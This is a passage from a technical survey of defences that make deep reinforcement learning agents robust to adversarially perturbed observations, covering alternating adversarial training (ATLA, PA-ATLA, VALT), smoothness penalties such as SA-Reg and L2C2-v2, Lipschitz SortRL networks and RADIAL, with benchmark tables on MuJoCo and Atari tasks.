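Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) puts this attack into a loop like RARL's. Each iteration uses PPO to train the agent against the current adversary, then to train the adversary against the updated agent. Both start from random weights, so the first attacks are weak and become stronger as the agent learns. This may be why ATLA agents learned to walk, while PPO agents under gradient attacks from the start of training barely moved.

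The agent's policy and value function both learn from the perturbed observation ŝ. When Zhang and colleagues gave them the true state s instead, the agent performed worse, which is consistent with the failure of PB-GT. They also found that agents sometimes needed a larger entropy bonus, a reward for keeping their actions random, because exploring is harder under attack.

Because the agent's task against a fixed adversary is a POMDP, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual feedforward network, which receives only the current observation, with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM carries an internal state from one step to the next. If a robot's sensors indicate that its torso is tilting left, although a moment ago it was upright and rotating right, an LSTM can give the new reading less weight because it conflicts with the earlier ones, while a feedforward network has only the current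 reading to act on.

Each training method was used to train 21 agents, and the reported results are for the agent with median robustness. The attacked return is an agent's lowest return across six kinds of attack, including SA-RL and Robust Sarsa. SA-PPO is PPO with the SA-Reg penalty and a feedforward network.

| Task | Return | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA, feedforward | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and SA-Reg |
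|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Nominal | 3,167 | 3,705 | 2,559 | 3,487 | 3,291 |
| | Attacked | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | Nominal | 4,472 | 4,487 | 3,138 | 3,920 | 3,842 |
| | Attacked | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | Nominal | 5,687 | 4,292 | 4,894 | 5,612 | 5,359 |
| | Attacked | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | Nominal | 7,117 | 3,632 | 5,417 | 5,766 | 6,157 |
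| | Attacked | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

ATLA raised the attacked return on every task, but with a feedforward network it never matched SA-PPO. The paper's text says it did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but the returns it reports for both are lower than SA-PPO's. With an LSTM, ATLA beat SA-PPO on those two tasks. Memory alone did not protect the agent, since an LSTM agent trained without an adversary fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack. The agent apparently has to experience false observations in training to learn to use its memory against them.

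Adding SA-Reg to ATLA raised the return under attack a lot on Ant and HalfCheetah, but by only 20 points on Walker2d. The gains on Hopper and Walker2d are within the variation between episodes. The Ant result is much more reliable, since the return under attack was 3,765 with a standard deviation of only 101.

These tests also address the worry about overfitting, because the SA-RL attack trained new adversaries from scratch against the finished agent. An agent that could beat only the adversary it trained with would have done badly. ATLA agents without SA-Reg may have had this problem on Ant, where the new adversaries cut the LSTM agent's return from 5,612 to 716. Another possible explanation is that the LSTM agent's training adversary was never strong, since it had to choose 111 numbers at every step.

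### PA-AD: choosing the harmful action first

SA-RL has to learn one output for each of the agent's inputs. Hopper has 11 inputs and the Atari DQN has 28,224. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and it can't explore tens of thousands of outputs effectively.

Most of the attacker's freedom to alter observations is useless. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that a false observation affects the return only through the action it makes the agent take. Showing the agent ŝ instead of s has the same effect as replacing the action probabilities π(·|s) with π(·|ŝ). An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the attacker is in effect choosing at most 18 probabilities.

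The Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD) attack has two parts, a director and an actor. The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the direction in which the agent's policy should change, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The actor is an optimisation procedure that involves no learning. It uses the gradients of the agent's network to find an observation in B(s) that moves the policy as far as possible in that direction.

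For example, suppose an agent in some state goes left with probability 0.7, stays with probability 0.2 and goes right with probability 0.1. The director has learned that going right leads to a trap a few steps later, so it outputs a shift in probability from left to right. The actor then finds a perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A gradient attack that only discouraged the best action might have made the agent stay, which could be harmless.

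Sun and colleagues prove that some worst-case attack lies on the outer boundary of the policies that the adversary can induce. The director therefore only has to learn a direction, and the actor can always push as far in that direction as the budget allows. In principle, this attack can be as strong as SA-RL's if the actor finds the furthest perturbation, but a gradient search may fail to find it. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the agent's weights. This restricts outside attackers but isn't a problem in adversarial training, where the designers own both networks.

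Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks on a range of Atari and MuJoCo tasks. In a later comparison on MuJoCo by Nakanishi and colleagues, PA-AD had an advantage only on Ant, the task with the most inputs. There, an ordinary PPO agent had a return of −404 against the strongest PA-AD adversary and 511 against the strongest SA-RL adversary. SA-RL did more damage on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. This makes sense if PA-AD is meant to cope with large observations, since these three tasks have at most 17 inputs and six action dimensions.

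PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues trained both methods themselves, with SA-Reg in every case except ATLA on Walker2d, and attacked the agents in eight ways:

| Task | Inputs | ATLA, nominal | ATLA, worst attack | PA-ATLA, nominal | PA-ATLA, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,484 | 1,806 | 2,522 | 1,020 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,948 | 2,359 | 3,370 | 1,625 |
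| HalfCheetah | 17 | 5,082 | 3,504 | 5,137 | 3,235 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,433 | 2,408 | 5,350 | 2,700 |

PA-ATLA again did better only on Ant, and not by much. These results say little about images, where the argument for PA-AD is strongest.

ATLA did worse here than in the original paper on three of the four tasks. On Ant with SA-Reg, its attacked return was 2,408 instead of 3,765. The new PA-AD attacks explain only part of the drop, since SA-RL alone reduced the return to 2,726. The rest may come from differences between the trained agents or from better-tuned attacks.

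### Virtual alternating training

ATLA trains the agent and the adversary in turn, each on fresh episodes against the other's current policy, which suits on-policy algorithms such as PPO. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC need far fewer environment steps because they reuse stored ones, but the stored steps soon stop reflecting the current agent and adversary.

Virtual alternating training (VALT), which Nakanishi and colleagues designed for off-policy algorithms, computes the adversary from the agent's own action values. Let V(s, ŝ) be the value of being in state s and acting as the policy would on seeing ŝ. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the adversary shows ŝ with probability proportional to

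exp( −V(s, ŝ) / τ ), for ŝ in B(s)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful observations. If two observations lead to values of 10 and 12, the adversary shows the more harmful one 88% of the time at τ = 1 but only 55% of the time at τ = 10. A small network learns to sample from this distribution. The other version, VALT-EPS, has a fixed probability of showing the worst observation that PGD can find, and otherwise shows a random observation from B(s).

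The agent's Bellman target is then the reward plus the discounted average of V(s′, ŝ′) over the observations this adversary might show next. VALT can compute this target for any step in memory, however old, because it recomputes the attack from the current values. A separate update improves the policy while holding the adversary fixed.

VALT's value update is robust learning, but its data collection also uses an idea from adversarial training. Its agents act on perturbed observations part of the time, usually about half. In VALT-SOFT, the adversary network generates the perturbations. VALT-EPS uses random noise instead, because running PGD at every step would be too slow.

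For a fair comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues also built SAC-PPO, which trains a SAC agent against a separate PPO adversary in the style of ATLA. The table gives the lowest return under eight attacks:

| Task | SAC | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | Steps, SAC-PPO | Steps, VALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,979 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 | 5.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Walker2d | 337 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 | 6.5 million | 1.5 million |
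| HalfCheetah | −51 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 | 6 million | 1 million |
| Ant | −1,953 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 | 13 million | 3 million |

VALT was clearly more robust than SAC-PPO on three tasks, using at most a quarter of the steps. Hopper is uninformative because an ordinary SAC agent was already robust there. For the same reason, part of VALT's advantage over ATLA, which scored 1,806 on Hopper, comes from SAC rather than the defence. SAC with the SA-Reg penalty was more robust than VALT on Walker2d, scoring 5,180, and PPO with the same penalty was more robust on Ant, scoring 3,196.

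In four of the eight cases, the most damaging attack on a VALT agent was PGD on the agent's own action values, a simple attack that requires no training. Good value estimates help the agent prepare for an attack, but an attacker can also use them to choose harmful perturbations.

### Moving opponents, extra samples and excess caution

When the adversary changes, an agent can lose skills it had already learned. Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA agents with an LSTM and SA-Reg at five points in training. On Hopper, the nominal return fell from 3,440 to 1,161 between the first and second tests, then recovered to 3,013. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the return reached 3,181 at 80% of training but ended at 2,244. The Walker2d agent's performance fluctuated similarly, while the Ant agent's improved fairly steadily. Zhang and colleagues say that training reliably converged, but performance on Hopper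 depends substantially on when training stops. An engineer could save copies of the agent during training and keep the one that best withstands attack.

Each solution to this problem keeps the adversary from changing too sharply. RAP spreads the agent's experience over several opponents, and the Stackelberg gradient accounts for the next response in advance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards both players for keeping their actions somewhat random, because the exact equilibrium can be too hard to find. VALT's soft adversary is based on the same reasoning, and Nakanishi and colleagues believe this is why it beat SAC-PPO. Their comparison can't confirm this, because SAC-PPO also had to learn from a replay buffer full of steps against outdated adversaries. Of these four methods, only VALT has evidence from attacks on observations.

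Nakanishi and colleagues trained ATLA and PA-ATLA for 10 million steps on most tasks and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as ordinary PPO. The adversary's own episodes account for the extra steps. Zhang and colleagues found that longer training made no difference to how ordinary agents performed under strong attacks, so the extra steps do not explain the robustness.

Training a separate adversary need not double the number of environment steps. RAP updates the agent and the active adversary from the same episodes, since every step contains the information that both need. ATLA could probably do the same, although each player would then learn from an opponent that is about to change. VALT needs no extra steps but has to compute the adversary at every update, so it saves the most when the simulator is slow or training uses a real robot.

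An agent that expects the worst may be too cautious and give up return when nobody attacks. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, feedforward ATLA agents lost between 14% and 30% of the nominal return of ordinary feedforward agents. LSTM ATLA agents lost only 1.5% on Ant compared with ordinary LSTM agents, and did better than them on the other three tasks. (The rise on Walker2d, from 2,785 to 3,920, is partly due to a weak ordinary agent.) A plausible reason is that an agent with memory can be cautious only when its observations look suspicious, while an agent without memory has to be cautious all the time. This may also help explain why Li and colleagues measured losses of up to 72% when they trained against the strongest adversary.

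The other remedy is to train against a milder adversary. This suits policies that must handle differences between a simulator and the real world, since those differences aren't chosen to cause harm. It is riskier against a deliberate attacker, who will use the whole budget. With α = 0.5, the Stackelberg adversary has no incentive to create situations in which every agent fails, so the agent may never learn to avoid places where such situations could arise.

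VALT has not solved the problem either. On Ant, VALT-SOFT became so pessimistic that training failed when all of its data came from attacked steps. Mixing in unattacked steps fixed this. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had a nominal return of 6,027, compared with 10,985 for ordinary SAC. The SAC agent lost all of its return under attack, so some of its speed may have depended on movements so finely balanced that a false reading would disrupt them.

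## Robust learning by penalising changes in the policy's output

An agent can learn to withstand false observations without receiving any in training. SA-Reg adds to the loss a penalty that grows when a small change in the observation would change the agent's action. The agent still learns from ordinary episodes, so there is no opponent to train, and early attacks can't stop the agent from learning the task.

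### From the bound to a penalty

The penalty comes from the bound on lost return, which is proportional to the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at the worst perturbed observation. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence, which limits it from above:

D_TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

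For a single, normally distributed action with mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ that is the same in every state, the divergence is the squared shift of the mean over twice the variance:

KL = ( μ(s) − μ(ŝ) )² / (2σ²)

For example, if a perturbation shifts the mean by 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.2² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.08, and the total variation distance is at most √(0.08 / 2) = 0.2. The exact distance is about 0.16, so the replacement loses little here. If σ were 0.1, the same shift would give a KL divergence of 2, 25 times as large.

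The bound also depends on the worst state in the task, which training cannot search for. SA-Reg instead sums the penalties over the states the agent visited. This was a practical shortcut in 2020, but the later version of the bound by Andam and colleagues justifies it, because that version uses an average over visited states.

### Versions for PPO, DDPG and DQN

For a PPO policy with several action components, the penalty for a visited state s is

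max ½ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ), over all ŝ in B(s)

where Σ is the covariance of the actions. Apart from the factor of ½, this is the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. PPO with this penalty is SA-PPO.

DDPG needs a different argument because its policy is deterministic. Any change of action, however slight, gives a total variation distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every action. If a perturbation moves the action by a small distance d, the distance between the two noisy policies is approximately 0.4 d/σ. (The published formula gives twice this value because it leaves out the usual factor of one half.) The noise only serves the derivation, and training simply penalises the largest d:

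max ‖ π(s) − π(ŝ) ‖, over all ŝ in B(s)

SA-DDPG's penalty is proportional to the distance the policy's output moves, and SA-PPO's is proportional to the square of that distance. Halving the distance therefore halves the penalty in SA-DDPG but cuts it by three quarters in SA-PPO, so SA-PPO puts relatively more weight on large changes.

In a DQN, a perturbation does no harm unless it changes which action has the highest Q-value. SA-DQN treats the action a\* that the network prefers at the true state as the correct one, and penalises

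max { Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*), −c }, for the worst ŝ in B(s) and the best rival action a

where c is a small positive constant. Suppose c is 0.5 and, at the worst observation, a\* has a value of 5.0 and its best rival 4.7. The action survives, but only by 0.3, so training keeps pushing the two values apart until the gap reaches 0.5. Beyond that point the penalty is constant and has no further effect. The Q-values may still change a good deal within the perturbation set, provided their order stays safe.

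### A training step of SA-PPO

SA-PPO repeats these steps:

1. Set the current attack budget. It rises in a straight line from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training and then stays there. On Hopper, with 976 iterations and a full budget of 0.075, it stops rising at iteration 732.
2. Run the policy for 2,048 steps without an attack, update the value function, and estimate the advantage A of each action.
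3. For every visited state, estimate the largest KL divergence within the current budget.
4. Change the policy to increase the average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A ) − κ · KL_max, where κ is the weight of the penalty. PPO makes ten passes over the batch in groups of 64 steps, then discards it.

(The published pseudocode minimises the PPO term and adds the penalty. Taken literally, this would train the agent to fail, so one sign must be a slip.)

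A full-strength penalty from the start would push the policy towards similar actions in neighbouring states before it has learned which states need different ones. The other two algorithms train without the penalty at first. SA-DDPG introduces it after one million steps and raises the budget over the next half a million. SA-DQN introduces it after 1.5 million of its 6 million frames and raises the budget to its full value over the next 4 million. The delay probably matters most for SA-DQN, because its penalty treats the network's preferred action as correct, which is a poor choice before the network is trained.

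### Searching for the worst input, or bounding it

Step 3 is the hard part because, as in the MAD attack, an ordinary gradient search starting from the true state never moves. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the noisy search that MAD also uses:

ŝ ← proj( ŝ + η ∇KL + √(2η/β) ξ )

Here η is the step size, ξ is standard normal noise, β controls the amount of noise, and proj moves the result back into the perturbation set. SA-PPO takes ten such steps. This did not make training ten times slower, because simulating the robot takes longer than updating a small policy network. The search returns one bad input, but a worse one may exist. Training can therefore reduce the penalty that the search finds while the true maximum stays high.

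Convex relaxation gives an upper limit on the penalty that holds for every input in the set. The simplest kind, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. Take a policy with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attack budget of 0.1. It has two hidden units and outputs a mean action μ:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

μ = h₁ − h₂

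ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the true input, h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.1 and μ is 0.2. Under attack, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The calculation then runs as follows:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and so does h₁.
- x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
- μ lies between 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

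No perturbation can push the action outside these limits, but they are too wide, since μ can only range from 0 to 0.4. The lower limit of −0.2 combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6. This happens because the intervals do not account for both units receiving the same inputs.

A tighter relaxation keeps track of it by using straight lines. Write z for x₁ + x₂ − 0.6. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.3, the bent graph of ReLU lies above the line z and below the line 0.75z + 0.075. Putting these lines in place of h₂ gives limits on μ in terms of the inputs themselves:

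0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.375 ≤ μ ≤ 0.6 − 2x₂

The left side is never below −0.05 and the right side never above 0.4. With σ = 0.5, the three ranges lead to quite different penalties:

| Method | Range of μ | Largest shift from 0.2 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Straight lines | −0.05 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Intervals | −0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Even in this tiny network, intervals quadruple the penalty. The errors usually grow with each layer, and loose limits can make training unstable. But intervals require only about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues combine them with a tighter method that works backwards from the output, which takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass. On Atari, training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 hours for SA-DQN with a gradient search and 50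 hours with relaxation.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalised agents with the same attacks as the adversarially trained ones. Each cell below gives the nominal return followed by the return under the strongest attack. The search uses SGLD for PPO and DDPG, and PGD for DQN.

| Algorithm | Task | No penalty | Penalty, search | Penalty, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
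| PPO | Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| PPO | Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| PPO | Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| DDPG | Ant | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| DDPG | Hopper | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| DDPG | InvertedPendulum | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| DDPG | Reacher | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
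| DDPG | Walker2d | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |
| DQN | Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| DQN | Freeway | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| DQN | BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

The penalty raised the return under attack in every row, whereas training under gradient attacks had mostly lowered it on the same tasks. The benefit varied widely. The SA-PPO agent that did best under attack on Humanoid lost only 8% of its return, while the one that did best on Hopper still lost 60%.

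Humanoid is also the clearest case of a penalty helping without any attack, as it raised nominal return by 26%. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method to check that the gain was not due to chance. They had also retuned ordinary PPO for this task, because the published settings gave it a return of only about 2,000. The robot has 376 inputs and is hard to train, and a smoother policy may be easier to learn.

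Relaxation did clearly better than search on the Atari games except Pong. On RoadRunner, the agent trained with relaxation scored about 44,700 under attack, against 20,402 for the one trained with PGD, and increasing the attack to 50 steps did not lower its score. On the robots, neither solution was consistently better. A short search may come close to the worst perturbation when the policy has a few dozen inputs but miss it when there are thousands, which would make an upper limit more useful there even if it is loose. This explanation does not fit Humanoid well, because SGLD did better there despite the 376 inputs.

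MAD is a weaker test of SA-PPO than Robust Sarsa because it maximises the quantity that the penalty keeps small. MAD reduced the relaxation-trained Hopper agent's return only to 3,443. Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,236 because it searches for the most damaging changes in action, even if those changes are small.

### What smoothness costs

A policy whose output can change only a little within each perturbation set can't react sharply to any change in its input. Suppose the penalty limits a robot's torque to a change of 0.1 for every 0.075 change in a joint angle, but the robot must swing its torque from −1 to 1 as the angle moves by 0.3 to avoid falling. The angle covers four steps of 0.075, so the torque can change by at most 0.4 instead of the 2 it needs. This loss of expressiveness explains why a very large penalty weight destroys nominal return. It may also be why the relaxation-trained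 agent on Freeway scored 30 without an attack instead of 34.

SA-Reg weights every state equally, including those where the choice of action makes no difference, such as when the ball in Pong is far away. Some of the policy's limited flexibility therefore goes into protecting decisions that don't matter. Because SA-Reg sums over states, many small improvements where the policy is already smooth can also outweigh one state where it is still erratic.

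The penalty also does not account for what happens after an action. Two changes of the same size count equally, even if one is harmless and the other makes the robot fall ten steps later. A learned adversary is trained to cause the second kind. In the most thorough test so far, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 differently configured Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD attackers for each method and task. On Walker2d, an agent trained with SA-Reg alone had a return of 6,129 without an attack and 401 under attack.

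That collapse looks like the result of ignoring long-term harm, but the same paper suggests that much of it came from the penalty's weight. Its RaC-SA method uses the same measure of change as SA-Reg and adjusts the weight λ during training:

λ ← max( 0, λ + ν(C − Δ) )

Here C is the loss of return an attack could cause, as estimated from the corrected bound, Δ is the loss the designers will tolerate, and ν is a step size. The weight rises while C is above Δ and falls once C is below it.

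| Task | SA-Reg, nominal | SA-Reg, worst attack | RaC-SA, nominal | RaC-SA, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

On Walker2d, adjusting the weight recovered most of the lost return with little reduction in nominal return. The fixed-weight agents may have been at a disadvantage, because Andam and colleagues first shortlisted agents by nominal return, which tends to favour weak penalties. Hopper provides better evidence that the penalty itself is inadequate. Adjusting the weight did not help there, and in the ATLA experiments no fixed weight had made a penalised Hopper agent perform as well as one trained against a learned adversary.

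In practice, the tolerance in RaC-SA is one more setting to tune rather than a real limit on lost return. If rewards reach 3 per step and the discounted return is 300, a tolerance of 20% allows a loss of 60. But at γ = 0.99 the constant in the bound is then 60,000, so the average total variation distance would have to stay below 0.001, which few useful policies could achieve. Against Robust Sarsa on Walker2d, RaC-SA kept a return of 4,858 with a tolerance of 10% but only 1,679 with 50%.

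### Networks that are smooth by construction

A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. A penalty only encourages this, and only near the states the agent visited. SortRL, the method in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023), instead scores each action with a network built so that no score can change by more than the largest change in any one input.

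An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, which can magnify a small change. A unit in SortRL adds a learned constant to each input, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and forms a weighted sum. The weights are fixed and add up to no more than 1. If each input changes by at most ε, then each absolute value, each sorted value and the weighted sum also change by at most ε. The same is true of every later layer, so the network's output also changes by at most ε.

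This means robustness can be checked by subtracting one action's score from another's. An attack with budget ε can lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise the second-best action's score by at most ε, so the chosen action cannot change if the margin between them is more than 2ε. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.26, the margin is 0.04, and no attack with a budget below 0.02, such as 5/255, can change the action.

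These networks are difficult to train by reinforcement learning. Every layer's output is non-negative, so an offset builds up from layer to layer. Correcting it requires an estimate of the layer's average output, which keeps drifting as the agent's behaviour changes. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary DQN or PPO agent first and record its actions in 50,000 to 100,000 unattacked states. The SortRL network then learns to imitate those actions. A second loss term widens the margin in states where the network already chooses the recorded action, and its relative weight grows during training.

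They compared SortRL with SA-DQN under ten-step PGD:

| Game | Method | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | SortRL | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,315 | 1,318 |
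| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 |

SortRL lost almost no return even at a budget of 5/255. The comparison at the two larger budgets is probably unfair to SA-DQN, which Zhang and colleagues trained for 1/255. At 1/255, the two methods differ mainly in nominal return, which is higher for SortRL on Freeway and BankHeist because SortRL stayed close to its ordinary teacher.

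Limiting how fast the scores change restricts a policy less than limiting how fast the action changes. Dividing all the scores by 100 makes them change 100 times more slowly and leaves every decision the same, so a SortRL policy can still switch abruptly from left to right. The same rescaling would change a robot's torque, because there the network's output is the action itself. This is probably why the smoothness constraint barely reduced performance on Atari, and it is a reason to doubt that the result would carry over to continuous control, which Nie and colleagues did not attempt.

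With discrete actions too, robust training can lower nominal return, as SortRL's was slightly below its teacher's on MountainCar and LunarLander. Nie and colleagues start from the ideal of a margin of at least 2ε in every state. This is unattainable in most tasks, because continuous scores have to tie somewhere between the states where the policy goes left and those where it goes right. Training can only try to keep these ties away from the states the agent usually visits, and an imitator learns nothing about states that its teacher never reached.

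### Smoother movement in robots

Robotics engineers also want smooth policies because a policy that overreacts to sensor noise makes the motors jitter, which wastes energy and can damage the robot. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) argues for penalties over special networks because robots have to act in real time and special networks take longer to compute each action.

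L2C2-v2 improves on a 2022 penalty called L2C2. For each recorded step from s to s′, it draws a nearby state by changing each input by a random amount, at most as much as that input changed during the step. If a joint moved by 0.3 and the torso by 0.01, the policy has to be smooth over a range of 0.3 for the joint and only 0.01 for the torso. SA-Reg normally uses one budget for all inputs at all times. Adapting the range leaves the policy free to vary outside that range, which should preserve more of its expressiveness.

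The original L2C2 had hardly smoothed anything, and Kobayashi and Yamanaka traced this to three faults. Its weights were meant to vary with the distance from s, but with many inputs they were almost always close to their minimum. It measured changes in the policy with the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1, so its gradient vanished where the policy changed most. Total variation has the same limit, which is another reason for SA-Reg to use KL divergence. L2C2 also averaged the penalty over each batch, which treats all states equally and neglects the worst ones.

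L2C2-v2 replaces the average with

T ln Σ exp( ℓᵢ / T )

where ℓᵢ is the penalty for one state and T is the average penalty in the batch. Suppose four states have penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so that T is 0.3. With a plain average, each state contributes a quarter of the pressure on the policy. With the new formula, the last state contributes 83%. The change would be easy to make in SA-Reg, and it would help with erratic states. It would not identify the states in which a mistake is costly, since it ranks them by how much the action changes.

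In simulation, L2C2-v2 made movement smoother in all six combinations of three tasks and two learning algorithms, and improved the return in five. On Ant, where the reward depends on speed, stronger smoothing made the robot slower. On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, L2C2-v2 reduced joint speeds, torques and energy use while the robot followed commands about as accurately as before. When the commands switched abruptly and required twice the sideways speed, the robot fell over with an ordinary policy but kept walking with the smoothed one.

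Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested with random noise and sudden commands, so their results provide little evidence about attacks, which do far more damage than random noise of the same size. The results do show that a well-placed penalty need not reduce performance, even on hardware.

### Regularisation and robustness to rewards and dynamics

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that regularisation and robustness are exactly equivalent for a different kind of uncertainty, in which the agent sees the true state but doesn't know the rewards exactly. If the vector of rewards in a state may differ from its estimate by at most a distance α, the worst case lowers the expected reward by α‖π(·|s)‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. Maximising the worst-case return is therefore the same as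 maximising the ordinary return minus this penalty. The penalty is α for an agent that always takes the same action, but only 0.71α for one that flips a coin between two actions. Uncertain dynamics add a second penalty, which also grows with the size of the value function, hence "twice regularized". On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds by solving the worst-case problem directly. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) returns to the same equivalence. Neither penalty compares the policy's behaviour at neighbouring observations, which matters when an adversary falsifies them. For that problem SA-Reg has only an upper bound on the loss, so a small penalty does not guarantee a high return under attack.

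## Robust learning by optimising worst-case losses and values

SA-Reg penalises changes in the policy's output according to their size, so a harmless change can receive the same penalty as a disastrous one. Later robust learning methods also account for how good or bad each action is. Depending on the method, the worst case is the highest training loss, the lowest future return, or the largest error in the agent's value estimates.

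### RADIAL: bounding the training loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, start from the losses that DQN and PPO already use. Their method, RADIAL, minimises

κ L_nom + (1 − κ) L_adv

where L_nom is the ordinary loss and L_adv accounts for attacks. They set κ to 0.8 for DQN and 0.5 for PPO. RADIAL uses interval bounds to limit the network's outputs over the perturbation set, and computes L_adv from those limits.

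For DQN, the most direct version bounds the squared error. Let T be the usual target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and suppose the value of the action taken can range from Q_low to Q_high within the perturbation set. The squared error is largest at one end of that range, so it never exceeds

max{ (T − Q_low(s, a))², (T − Q_high(s, a))² }

If the target is 10 and the unattacked Q-value is 9.5, the ordinary loss is 0.25. If an attack could move the Q-value anywhere between 7 and 11, the bound on the loss is 9. RADIAL adds similar terms that penalise how far the values of the actions not taken can move.

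This version performed badly on some games. On Pong, its agents averaged 9.9 without an attack, while an ordinary DQN scores 21. On Freeway, they scored 21.75 at every attack budget, which suggests that they had stopped responding to the screen. A likely reason is that the loss penalises any change in the Q-values, even when their order stays the same.

The version that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend penalises only movement that could lead to a worse action:

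L_adv = Σ D(b) · max{ 0, Q_high(s, b) − Q_low(s, a) + ½D(b) }

The sum is over the alternative actions b, and D(b) = max{ 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) } is the value the agent would lose by taking b instead of a. The other factor is the overlap between the two ranges plus a safety margin of half the difference in value.

Suppose action a is worth 10 but could appear to be worth as little as 9 under attack. Two rivals show how the penalty works:

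| Rival action | Value | Highest value under attack | Loss if chosen | Overlap plus margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 8 | 8.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| c | 9.9 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.155 |

An attack might well make the agent choose c but can't make it choose b. Even so, the penalty for b is larger, because b is much worse and its range comes too close to a's.

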